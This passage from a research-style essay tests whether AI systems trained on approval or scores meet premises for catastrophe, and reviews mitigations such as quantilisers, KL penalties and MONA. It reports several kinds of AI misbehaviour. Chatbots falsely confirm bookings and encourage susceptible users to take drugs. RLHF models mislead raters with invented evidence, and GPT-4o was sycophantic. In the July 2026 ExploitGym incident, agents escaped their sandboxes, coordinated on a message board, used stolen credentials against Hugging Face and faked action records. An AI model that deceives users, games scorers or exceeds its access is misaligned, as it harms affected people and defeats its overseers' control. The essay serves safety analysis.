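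Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give reasons to doubt that this accuracy would last. They write that learned models generally do well on new inputs that resemble their training data, but fail when features that used to occur together no longer do. For example, a vision model trained to recognise insects in natural photographs may miss them on an unusual background because it learned to associate insects with leaves. A model might similarly have learned that approval and well-being go together, as they usually do in human writing, and so misjudge a world that had one without the other. Maier and colleagues expect such errors to persist as models and datasets grow.

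They also argue that, under strong enough optimisation, any such gap between what developers want and what a system learns should by default make the developers worse off. A gap alone doesn't imply this. In the square-root example, a machine that gave everything else half its proper weight would have a seriously mistaken objective, but people would still be better off than at the start.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives some support to both sides. It proves that however closely a proxy has to match people's values, some proxy that meets the standard is catastrophic. The proof constructs one by changing the true values only in a very small region around the worst possible outcome, which a maximiser could then pursue. But the paper describes this proxy as "not particularly natural", and predicts that if the standard is strict, the most natural proxies will be well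 aligned with people. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how often training would produce a catastrophic proxy.

The same paper considers a proxy that has been checked at only one point, the worst outcome of all. Such a proxy can't be totally catastrophic, because it has to give that outcome its true, very low value. This suggests that judgements about terrible outcomes improve safety more than the same number of judgements about ordinary ones. Human writing contains plenty of judgements about terrible outcomes, and almost all of it treats the death of everyone as very bad. A learned objective could be wrong about many finer points of what people value and still avoid the original scenario, as long as it also treated the death of everyone as very bad. It would be less reliable against outcomes that don't look terrible, such as a world of people whom a machine has altered to be easily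 pleased.

In ordinary RLHF, however, people rate answers rather than whole outcomes. They can take account of food, health or the safety limits on a power grid only if the answer shows how these would be affected. The score omits consequences that raters can't see, much as a handwritten proxy omits an attribute its designer forgot. Whether the trained system's own objective gives those things any weight is a separate question, and the doubts about premise 1 apply to it too.

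None of these theorems gives a probability of disaster or shows that real AI systems will behave like the optimisers they describe. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who edited the Alignment Newsletter, liked Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model as a formal version of several ideas in the field, but he thought maximising expected utility was a poor model of what AI systems would be like by default. Marklund and colleagues partly agree about current systems, because developers often stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed weights, which isn't explicitly optimising any outcome-based objective. The model might still behave as if it were, and they leave open when such a system would be safe.

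## What do present AI systems trained on approval and scores do?

These theorems assume that a machine will find the best available way to raise its score. Developers have also seen how many real systems behave after being trained on human ratings and automatic scores. None has turned matter into smiley faces, but several have won approval they didn't deserve. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked another company's computers, apparently mainly to learn how a program was grading them.

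### Wrong answers that people approve

A rater in a hurry may approve a wrong answer because it looks right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers more accurate or more convincing. They used two small language models with about 7 billion weights each. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote computer programs.

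The researchers then had people judge each model's work from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task. The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They earned more money for correct judgements.

The researchers tried two reward models for the question-answering model. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers, and the other on judgements from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two chatbots. The researchers didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model for programs, so they watched how the students checked programs. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one, so the researchers gave a program full marks if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The correlation between this score and a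 student's verdict was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two students' verdicts.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong judgements before RLHF | Wrong judgements after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

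The answers were hardly more correct than before. In the first row, the readers did worse than chance. With the same reward model, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model defended its mistakes with invented or selectively chosen evidence. The programming model's code became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

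The short time limit probably made these effects larger. A typical passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so readers with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The programming result is also partly due to a reward that counted only two easy tests. The Chatbot Arena result is harder to dismiss, because developers commonly use that kind of data.

Premise 2 holds here in a modest form. A small model may have had little room to improve on hard questions, so arguing more persuasively was an easier way to raise its score. But the approval was real, even if the judges were mistaken about what they were approving. Each answer was also a separate task, and the model had no use for more resources after writing it.

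It is unclear whether the models were trying to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues tested them with a detection method based on a model's internal activity. The method had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models. This may be because RLHF had taught them a persuasive style without giving them any aim of deceiving people.

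### Users who reward bad advice

Chatbot companies can also train on feedback from their users, who rate answers free of charge by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what this might teach a model. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. The model talked to simulated users, whose messages and ratings came from other language models. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained it to produce more of what earned a thumbs-up and less of what earned a thumbs-down.

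In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight but its booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip by asking about the weather in New York. In other settings, it agreed with extreme political opinions and encouraged people who were tempted to take drugs or steal. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

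When its booking tool is broken, a chatbot can't make a booking, but it can still falsely confirm one. The false confirmation is a small proxy artefact because it earns the rating that a real booking would have earned.

Most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy setting with only 2% of users responding well to such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave ordinary advice to nearly everyone else. Some made-up ratings show why this pays. Suppose ordinary users give sound advice 0.8 and harmful encouragement 0.2, while susceptible users give them 0.3 and 0.9:

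| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.214 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802 |

The third policy gets the best average no matter how few users are susceptible, as long as the chatbot can identify them. But it raises the average by only 0.012, so a developer looking at averages would hardly notice it. In the experiment, standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one that targeted the 2%.

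Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, which the second model was less likely to catch.

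The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful replies by claiming they were good for the user, and it very rarely stated a harmful motive. If that reasoning was accurate, the chatbot didn't have approval as its objective, and premise 1 was false of it. But as with o3, a model's written reasoning may not reveal its motives.

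No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of their simulated ratings were unrealistic. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. These chatbots were not following a long-term plan to win approval, and they had no way to gather resources for one. This is little evidence about what a better long-term planner would do.

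### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI tried something similar with real users a few months later. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy* is the usual name for a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. According to its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

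OpenAI trains its models on several scores, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the effect of its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Giving user ratings more weight can push a model towards flattery during training, even if the ratings themselves don't change. Suppose a frank answer gets 8 on the main score and 4 from users, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4.

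User ratings were one of several possible causes. The same update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures for the effect of each change. The explanation therefore supports the claim that user ratings contributed to the sycophancy, but not the claim that they alone would have caused it.

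Approval also affected the decision to release the model. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It had trained the model partly on user approval and then relied on user approval to check the result. A fault in the ratings could therefore go unnoticed at both stages, much as a human altered by Hibbard's machine would report that it had done well.

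The episode confirms part of what Williams and colleagues had warned about, since real users seem to have given higher ratings to replies that were bad for some of them. OpenAI didn't report that GPT-4o had learned to single out susceptible people, and no one showed that the model wanted approval rather than having become more agreeable. It answered messages one at a time, acquired no resources, and could not stop its developers from replacing it within days.

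### Output that only a scorer would want

People enjoyed some of GPT-4o's flattery. Output that scores well although nobody likes it would be more like a molecular smiley. Wen and colleagues list an example from 2017, in which Romain Paulus and colleagues trained a language model to summarise texts using a score called ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with summaries written by people. The model got high scores for summaries that were barely readable.

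In another of their examples, a reward model learned from users' votes on answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A language model trained on the reward model's scores wrote longer answers of lower quality. Wang and colleagues group wordiness with sycophancy and exaggerated politeness. All three are surface features that tend to accompany good answers but are easier to produce.

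A system trained on an AI judge's verdicts is optimising one model's estimate of what people value, and it can learn to cater to that judge's biases. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed judge might give the same score to a valid proof and a completely invented argument. If so, training does not favour the proof, and the invented argument may be easier to produce.

None of these systems gains anything by making more and more artefacts, because each prompt calls for a single answer. By contrast, OpenAI describes a boat-racing agent that learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Every hit earned more points, so its score had no natural stopping point, as premise 3 requires. But the points had nothing to do with human approval, and the agent could use nothing outside the game.

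### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents took other people's resources while trying to score well on a test. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into a test program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. Some agents escaped the isolated computers they were supposed to work on and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

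Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model ran roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, ran most or all of the rest.

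Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be solved as intended. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI also found that the incident mainly involved agents that used an unusually large amount of reasoning, and that some took greater risks as they reasoned more. This pattern fits the idea that optimisation pressure brings out a proxy's faults, though an agent with an impossible task would also have had more reason to keep thinking.

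*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by a Redwood researcher, reports that the agents had a general way to produce the flags within four hours. They kept working because they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. They spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version did not include. OpenAI writes that they "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

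### What were the agents after?

METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI put more emphasis on agents looking up solutions, which it called a primary driver of the incident.

The two accounts overlap. METR used AI to classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason for each. Of these agents, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, so at least 86 sought both. When the AI picked one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and earlier work for about 30%. The researchers had little time to check these classifications.

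Both reasons are consistent with pursuing a score. The agents also acted on what they believed the scorer rewarded, as the late version of o3 did in the experiments that changed models' beliefs about their grader. Training may have caused part of this behaviour. OpenAI found that during one training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and that training then reinforced this searching.

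However, the agents were trying to satisfy an automatic scorer, not to win human approval. Some of them prepared easier versions of the programs they were supposed to break into. Others experimented with false records of their own actions. METR found such records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, and all of the records were small tests. These were attempts to make proxies that would pass a program's check as legitimate solutions. The investigators found very little reasoning about deceiving people. But they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, for much of this work, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

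### Resources as a means to a pass mark

In ExploitGym, agents that already had their flags went on to seek more access because they doubted that the scorer would accept the flags. They did this even though each task is graded pass or fail, which should limit an agent's desire for resources. This is a real example of planners wanting more resources because they are unsure of reaching the top score.

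Of the 100 agents whose reasons METR classified, 66 sought infrastructure or credentials that the group could share. Many had no clear plan for how the attack would help with their own task and were looking for anything useful. OpenAI also describes agents that had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were gathering access, information and credentials for the group. Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted that such resources would be useful to systems with many different goals.

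The agents used other people's computers to run programs and search for information, but they did not convert what they took into anything, and they showed no interest in owning computers for their own sake. Some also stopped when the risk outweighed the gain, as expected of a system with a reachable top score. One agent planned an experiment to help the others learn more about the scorer, then called it off because it estimated that the experiment might have a 20% chance of ruining the agent's own result. It was more than 90% sure that its existing answer would work, and thought the experiment could help only in the remaining cases, which it put at under 5%.

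Other agents instead gave up their own chances of success so that they could help the group. One agreed to end its run early, although it still had a very large budget, so that the others could learn about the scorer. It had concluded that its own score was probably already lost. This is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its score on its own task, because the agent that stopped would never see the benefit. It also doesn't fit the prediction that an agent will protect its own existence whatever its goal. OpenAI thinks the cooperation began as a side effect of training agents to work together on shared tasks.

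By cooperating, agents with limited runs kept a joint project going for days, even after individual agents had stopped. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then organised hundreds of others. The attack still faded after many runs ended on 12 July, and nothing suggests that any agent wanted to keep gathering resources once the scorer no longer mattered.

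### Did the agents care about anyone else?

The agents showed some concern for other people, which bears on premise 5. They often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few declined to join. One saw an ethical risk in restarting or deleting the company's servers and decided not to, but it kept using stolen credentials. Another objected to a plan to email a dataset's owner, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

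These scruples seldom changed what the agents did. Of 533 agents already established on the message board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none tried to.

How much weight the models gave to other people's interests also depended heavily on the setting. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT normally uses. A fixed objective that gave outsiders no weight would not obviously produce such a large change, although a model might also behave better because it expected closer supervision.

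### Does any case meet all five premises?

| Case | 1. An approval proxy is the objective | 2. Something scores better for its cost than what people wanted | 3. More resources keep raising the score | 4. The system plans and can get resources | 5. People's losses have too little weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive wrong answers (Wen and colleagues) | Not shown | Yes | No | No | Not tested |
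| Chatbots trained on simulated users (Williams and colleagues) | Possible, but not shown | Yes | No | No | Yes, for susceptible users |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | Not shown | Yes | No | No | In some conversations |
| Boat-racing agent (OpenAI) | No, it collected game points | Yes | Until the game ended | Only within the game | Nobody lost anything |
| Hugging Face incident (METR) | No, the target was an automatic scorer | The agents hoped so | Only by making a pass more likely | Yes, on computer networks | Yes, with some exceptions |

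No publicly known system meets all five premises. The systems scored by human approval were chatbots that acquired no resources, and the agents that did take resources were trying to satisfy a program. Anthropic's deliberately trained model, which tried to please reward models in general, comes closest to premise 1, but it could not gather resources on a large scale.

Premise 2 has by far the most support. It held in the cases of the readers with three minutes, the simulated travellers, the users of GPT-4o and the summary score, even though the AI systems involved were very different and most were not especially capable. Premise 4 has become much easier to believe since July 2026, at least for access to computers, but controlling computers is still a long way from controlling a planet's matter and energy.

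Premise 3 has the least support. The boat's score could keep rising, but only inside a game, and the ExploitGym agents sought resources to pass a test. None of the systems showed a lasting objective of getting as much approval as possible, but they had little opportunity to show one. A chatbot's task ends with its reply and an agent's with its run, so a system whose objective extended beyond those limits might have behaved the same way.

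## Which designs make the outcome less likely?

A lasting objective could go unnoticed while a system's tasks are short, so some researchers have sought designs that would make one of the five premises false from the start. Some of these designs limit how hard a system searches for a high score. Others have people judge the system's actions instead of the results, or leave its objective open to correction.

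### Picking from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the *quantiliser* as an alternative to the maximiser, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as an "error-tolerant" design. It needs a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted way of acting, such as imitating what people ordinarily do. The system ranks the actions by its proxy, keeps only the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

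If q is 1%, the actions that remain become 100 times as likely as before, and the others never happen. The expected cost of any harm can therefore rise at most a hundredfold, however badly the proxy misjudges it:

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

If one ordinary plan in a billion would kill someone, the quantiliser picks such a plan at most once in ten million choices, even if those plans score highest on the proxy.

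Quantilising works against premise 2, because an artefact can score very highly and still be an unlikely choice. MIRI gives the example of a maximiser whose goal is to make money on the stock market and doesn't include avoiding a crash. A quantiliser that chose from the best 1% of ordinary traders' plans would seldom cause a crash, because very few of those plans would. Similarly, hardly any ordinary human plan would fill a galaxy with smiley faces.

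A quantiliser gives little protection if bad actions are common. In Gans's example with three answers, the least acceptable answer has the highest proxy score, and the model writes it 2% of the time. With q at 50%, a quantiliser gives this answer 4% of the time and the best one otherwise, so average acceptability rises from 0.743 to 0.88. With q at 2% or lower, it gives only the bad answer, and acceptability falls to 0.4. Flattery is common in ordinary conversation, so a quantiliser could still win approval by flattering people.

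*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. It also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Records of human behaviour include fraud and war, and they contain few examples of how to use abilities that nobody has had before. The limit also applies to each choice separately, so if the system picks three steps in a row, each from the top 1%, a particular sequence can become a million times as likely.

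Competition would push developers towards a smaller q. If the scores of ordinary actions follow a normal distribution, the top 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 0.01% average about 4.0. A developer who cut q from 1% to 0.01% would therefore see a clear improvement in the score. The limit on harm would also rise from 100-fold to 10,000-fold, but nobody would notice this until something went wrong.

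### Staying close to a base model

RLHF usually has a different restraint, the β · D penalty for moving away from a reference model. Theorem 3 of Marklund and colleagues, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", gives some support to restraints like this. Their other theorems concern agents that optimise a proxy fully. Here the agent starts from P₀, an even mixture of the best policies that anyone could choose without information about the environment or the designers' wishes. It then moves to the mixture P that maximises

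λ × (expected proxy score) − D(P ‖ P₀)

λ is the optimisation pressure, so a small λ keeps the agent close to where it started. The theorem says that however little information the designers can supply, some proxy carrying no more than that amount, combined with some value of λ, makes the agent do better than its starting point.

An untrained robot might be equally likely to fall to the left, where there is a vase, or to the right. A proxy with a little information about broken vases could make the robot slightly more likely to fall to the right, which is already an improvement. The theorem requires some chance that the starting policies differ in true value, as falling left and falling right do here. If they were all equally good, the agent would gain nothing by choosing among them.

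The theorem doesn't show how to find the right proxy or the right λ, and the improvement may be tiny. Finding them matters because in Gans's example a moderate penalty improved the answers, while a weak one made them much worse. Marklund and colleagues also point out that restraining an agent limits how useful it can be.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that even a strict penalty can fail if the proxy's errors have heavy tails. D is an average over everything the model does, so a model can keep D small by behaving normally almost all the time and very occasionally producing something with an enormous proxy score.

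Suppose certain odd strings each add t points to an answer's score. To raise its average score by 100 points, a model has to use them in a fraction 100/t of its answers. The penalty depends on how rarely the reference model writes such strings. The table compares a power law, where the chance is 1/t³, with a light-tailed case, where it is e⁻ᵗ:

| Points each string adds (t) | Share of answers that need one | D with the power law | D with light tails |
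|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.22 | 100 |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 0.003 | 100 |
| 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.00004 | 100 |

If the bonuses follow a power law, the model can use larger bonuses to get the same 100 points for a smaller and smaller penalty, so raising β doesn't solve the problem. Larger bonuses don't give this advantage when the tails are light, because they are too rare.

Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean only that the proxy score can rise without limit while true value stays no better than it was before training. A chatbot that wrote a strange string in one answer out of a million would do little damage. But an agent that could seize a planet's resources might need to misbehave only once, which would barely increase a penalty based on its average behaviour. A quantiliser is safer in this respect because it limits the probability of each action separately. If the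 reference model writes a string once in a trillion answers, a 1% quantiliser will write it at most once in ten billion.

Kwa and colleagues also show that if errors have light tails and are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, gradually weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. They tested two openly available reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They then searched for strings that one of these models would score unusually highly. Using the highest-scoring string in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, with a D of about 13, so the penalty would easily have discouraged it.

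Kwa and colleagues searched only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, however, and the assumption of independence seems to fail in practice. Gao and colleagues found that true value fell under strong optimisation, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

A reward with an upper and a lower limit would prevent this failure but could cause others. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with such a reward would have no reason to consider huge gains or losses. Wang and colleagues recommend both limiting how far the model moves and changing the reward, because an unreliable reward stays unreliable under weaker optimisation, and even a reshaped one fails if it is optimised too hard.

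### Approving an action before anyone sees the result

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which choose the action that an overseer would rate most highly, rather than the action that will lead to the most approval. A machine scored on how delighted you look afterwards would do well by wiring your face into a permanent smile, but you would refuse if it had to propose the operation first. The design works against premise 4 because the overseer looks ahead, so the system doesn't have to compare future states of the world.

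Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method at Google DeepMind with a similar aim. Its full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come later in the episode, so it can strengthen an early action that prepares a later cheat. MONA trains each action only on

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

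Here, s is the situation, a is the action, r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. If an action makes cheating possible at the next step, the reward for that cheating never reinforces the earlier action.

Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. The tests were scored on correctness but not on thoroughness. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, and its programs did badly on a better set of tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, its measured score was lower but its programs were better. The researchers had instructed the model to start as a bad programmer so that it had something to learn, which may have affected how it learned.

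In the other experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its tone, so that it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. With MONA, the model did roughly as well as possible without using nationality.

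The last experiment used a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera would detect it and end the episode. By blocking the camera with a box, the agent could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed, using data released by the DeepMind team, that an ordinarily trained network cheated 91.5% of the time. A network trained with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

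That version of MONA had an ideal overseer. When Heath replaced the overseer with a learned model, the best version still never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this low rate to insufficient training. The runs had at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so they are weak evidence about how a learned overseer would perform.

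### Deceiving the overseer, and paying for safety

An overseer can still be wrong about an action. Farquhar and colleagues show that a MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate the approval it gets for its current step, for example by making a rater think the action will turn out well. Flattery takes only one reply, so MONA wouldn't have prevented the kind of flattery users saw in GPT-4o. In the programming experiment, the model could also have cheated in a single step by writing a program that listed the expected answers.

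Cheating over several steps can return if approval depends on results. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used the result as the approval. The model in training learned to signal the nationality to the copy. The researchers also describe an overseer who consults a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. The traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the cheating without understanding it.

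The safest form of approval requires overseers to see for themselves how an action would help them finish the task. But this rules out good ideas they can't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

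Developers can recover some of this performance by counting rewards several steps ahead during training. In the grid world, longer horizons often helped when the overseer's judgement was poor, but they also made cheating more likely. A company under pressure could lengthen the horizon a little at a time, and each change might look harmless in tests.

In its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), DeepMind argues that making a system optimise less strongly while it is in use would weaken all its planning, and doesn't expect the trade-off to be worthwhile. It is more favourable to short-sighted training, which leaves performance over short periods intact. But this training removes only the incentive that later rewards would create. A model that acquired a long-term goal some other way could still plan for it, so premise 1 matters here too.

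### Leaving the objective open

A machine gains nothing by changing people if its objective uses the values they had before it changed them. Hibbard admitted that his proposed machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy, and he replaced the proposal in a 2012 paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. By then he favoured objectives that a machine calculates from its own model of the world over rewards that it receives from outside. A machine with such an objective can judge every possible future by what people value now, so it has no more reason to alter them than Machine B had to tamper with its smile counter.

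The machine might still deceive or alter people who were about to interfere with its plans. It also needs an accurate model of what they value, and a strong search could find the places where that model is wrong. Using today's values forever is also a problem, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

Stuart Russell proposes building systems that are uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence about it. Suppose a system estimates that a plan has an 80% chance of benefiting people by 10 points and a 20% chance of harming them by 20. If it acts without asking, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. If it asks first, and people allow the plan only when it is good for them, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. The system therefore has a reason to ask, and to let people stop it.

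That reason to ask weakens as the system becomes more confident. At 99%, acting is worth 9.7 points and asking is worth 9.9, so the system would act without asking if the delay lost it half a point. This would be fine if its confidence were justified, but it might have misunderstood how people's behaviour reflects what they want.

A forged answer is useless to a system of this kind if the system understands where answers come from. A yes from Yudkowsky's molecular loudspeakers would give it no evidence about what people want. Such a system would also have to take protests seriously, as in Loosemore's argument. But if its designers had told it to count every yes as proof, it would count the loudspeakers' answers too. It could also draw the wrong conclusions from people who were sincerely mistaken, such as the readers who approved persuasive wrong answers.

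Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy continually while the agent works. The agent could get people's comments on its actions, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn what people want by observing the world. Designers would then have to supply less information in advance. The theorems about catastrophe apply only to an objective fixed beforehand, so they don't rule this approach out. But Marklund and colleagues haven't proved that it would be safe, and they leave the question to future work.

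Corrections help only if they arrive before the agent does something irreversible, and only if the agent hasn't manipulated the people who make them. They also take time. A company whose agents stopped to ask would be at a disadvantage to one whose agents didn't, especially if most of the questions were unnecessary.

### What present training uses

Developers already use several of these restraints, though often in a weaker form:

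| Feature | Use in present training |
|---|---|
| Penalty for straying from a base model | Common in RLHF |
| Stopping training early | Common |
| Quantilising | Not standard, but best-of-n has a similar limit, since no answer can become more than n times as likely |
| Short-sighted training on approval | Partly, when people rate a chatbot's replies one at a time, but not when developers reward an agent for the final result of a long task |
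| Uncertainty about what people want | Not standard, since an ordinary reward model gives each answer a single number |
| Continued learning of preferences | Partly, since developers can collect new ratings between versions, but they often keep a model's weights fixed while people use it |

Developers commonly use the restraints that require them to give up the least. Staying close to a base model and stopping optimisation early can improve a product, because too much optimisation makes its answers worse. MONA, by contrast, requires developers to accept a lower measured score in exchange for protection against cheating that they may never detect.

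Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, which they consider too weak to need it. They advise developers to monitor for reward hacking first, but warn that training an agent to satisfy the monitor may teach it to hide the hacking. They compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They think MONA may become necessary once systems can cheat undetected or prevent people from correcting them. By then, a company could lose much more by giving up long-term planning than it would now.
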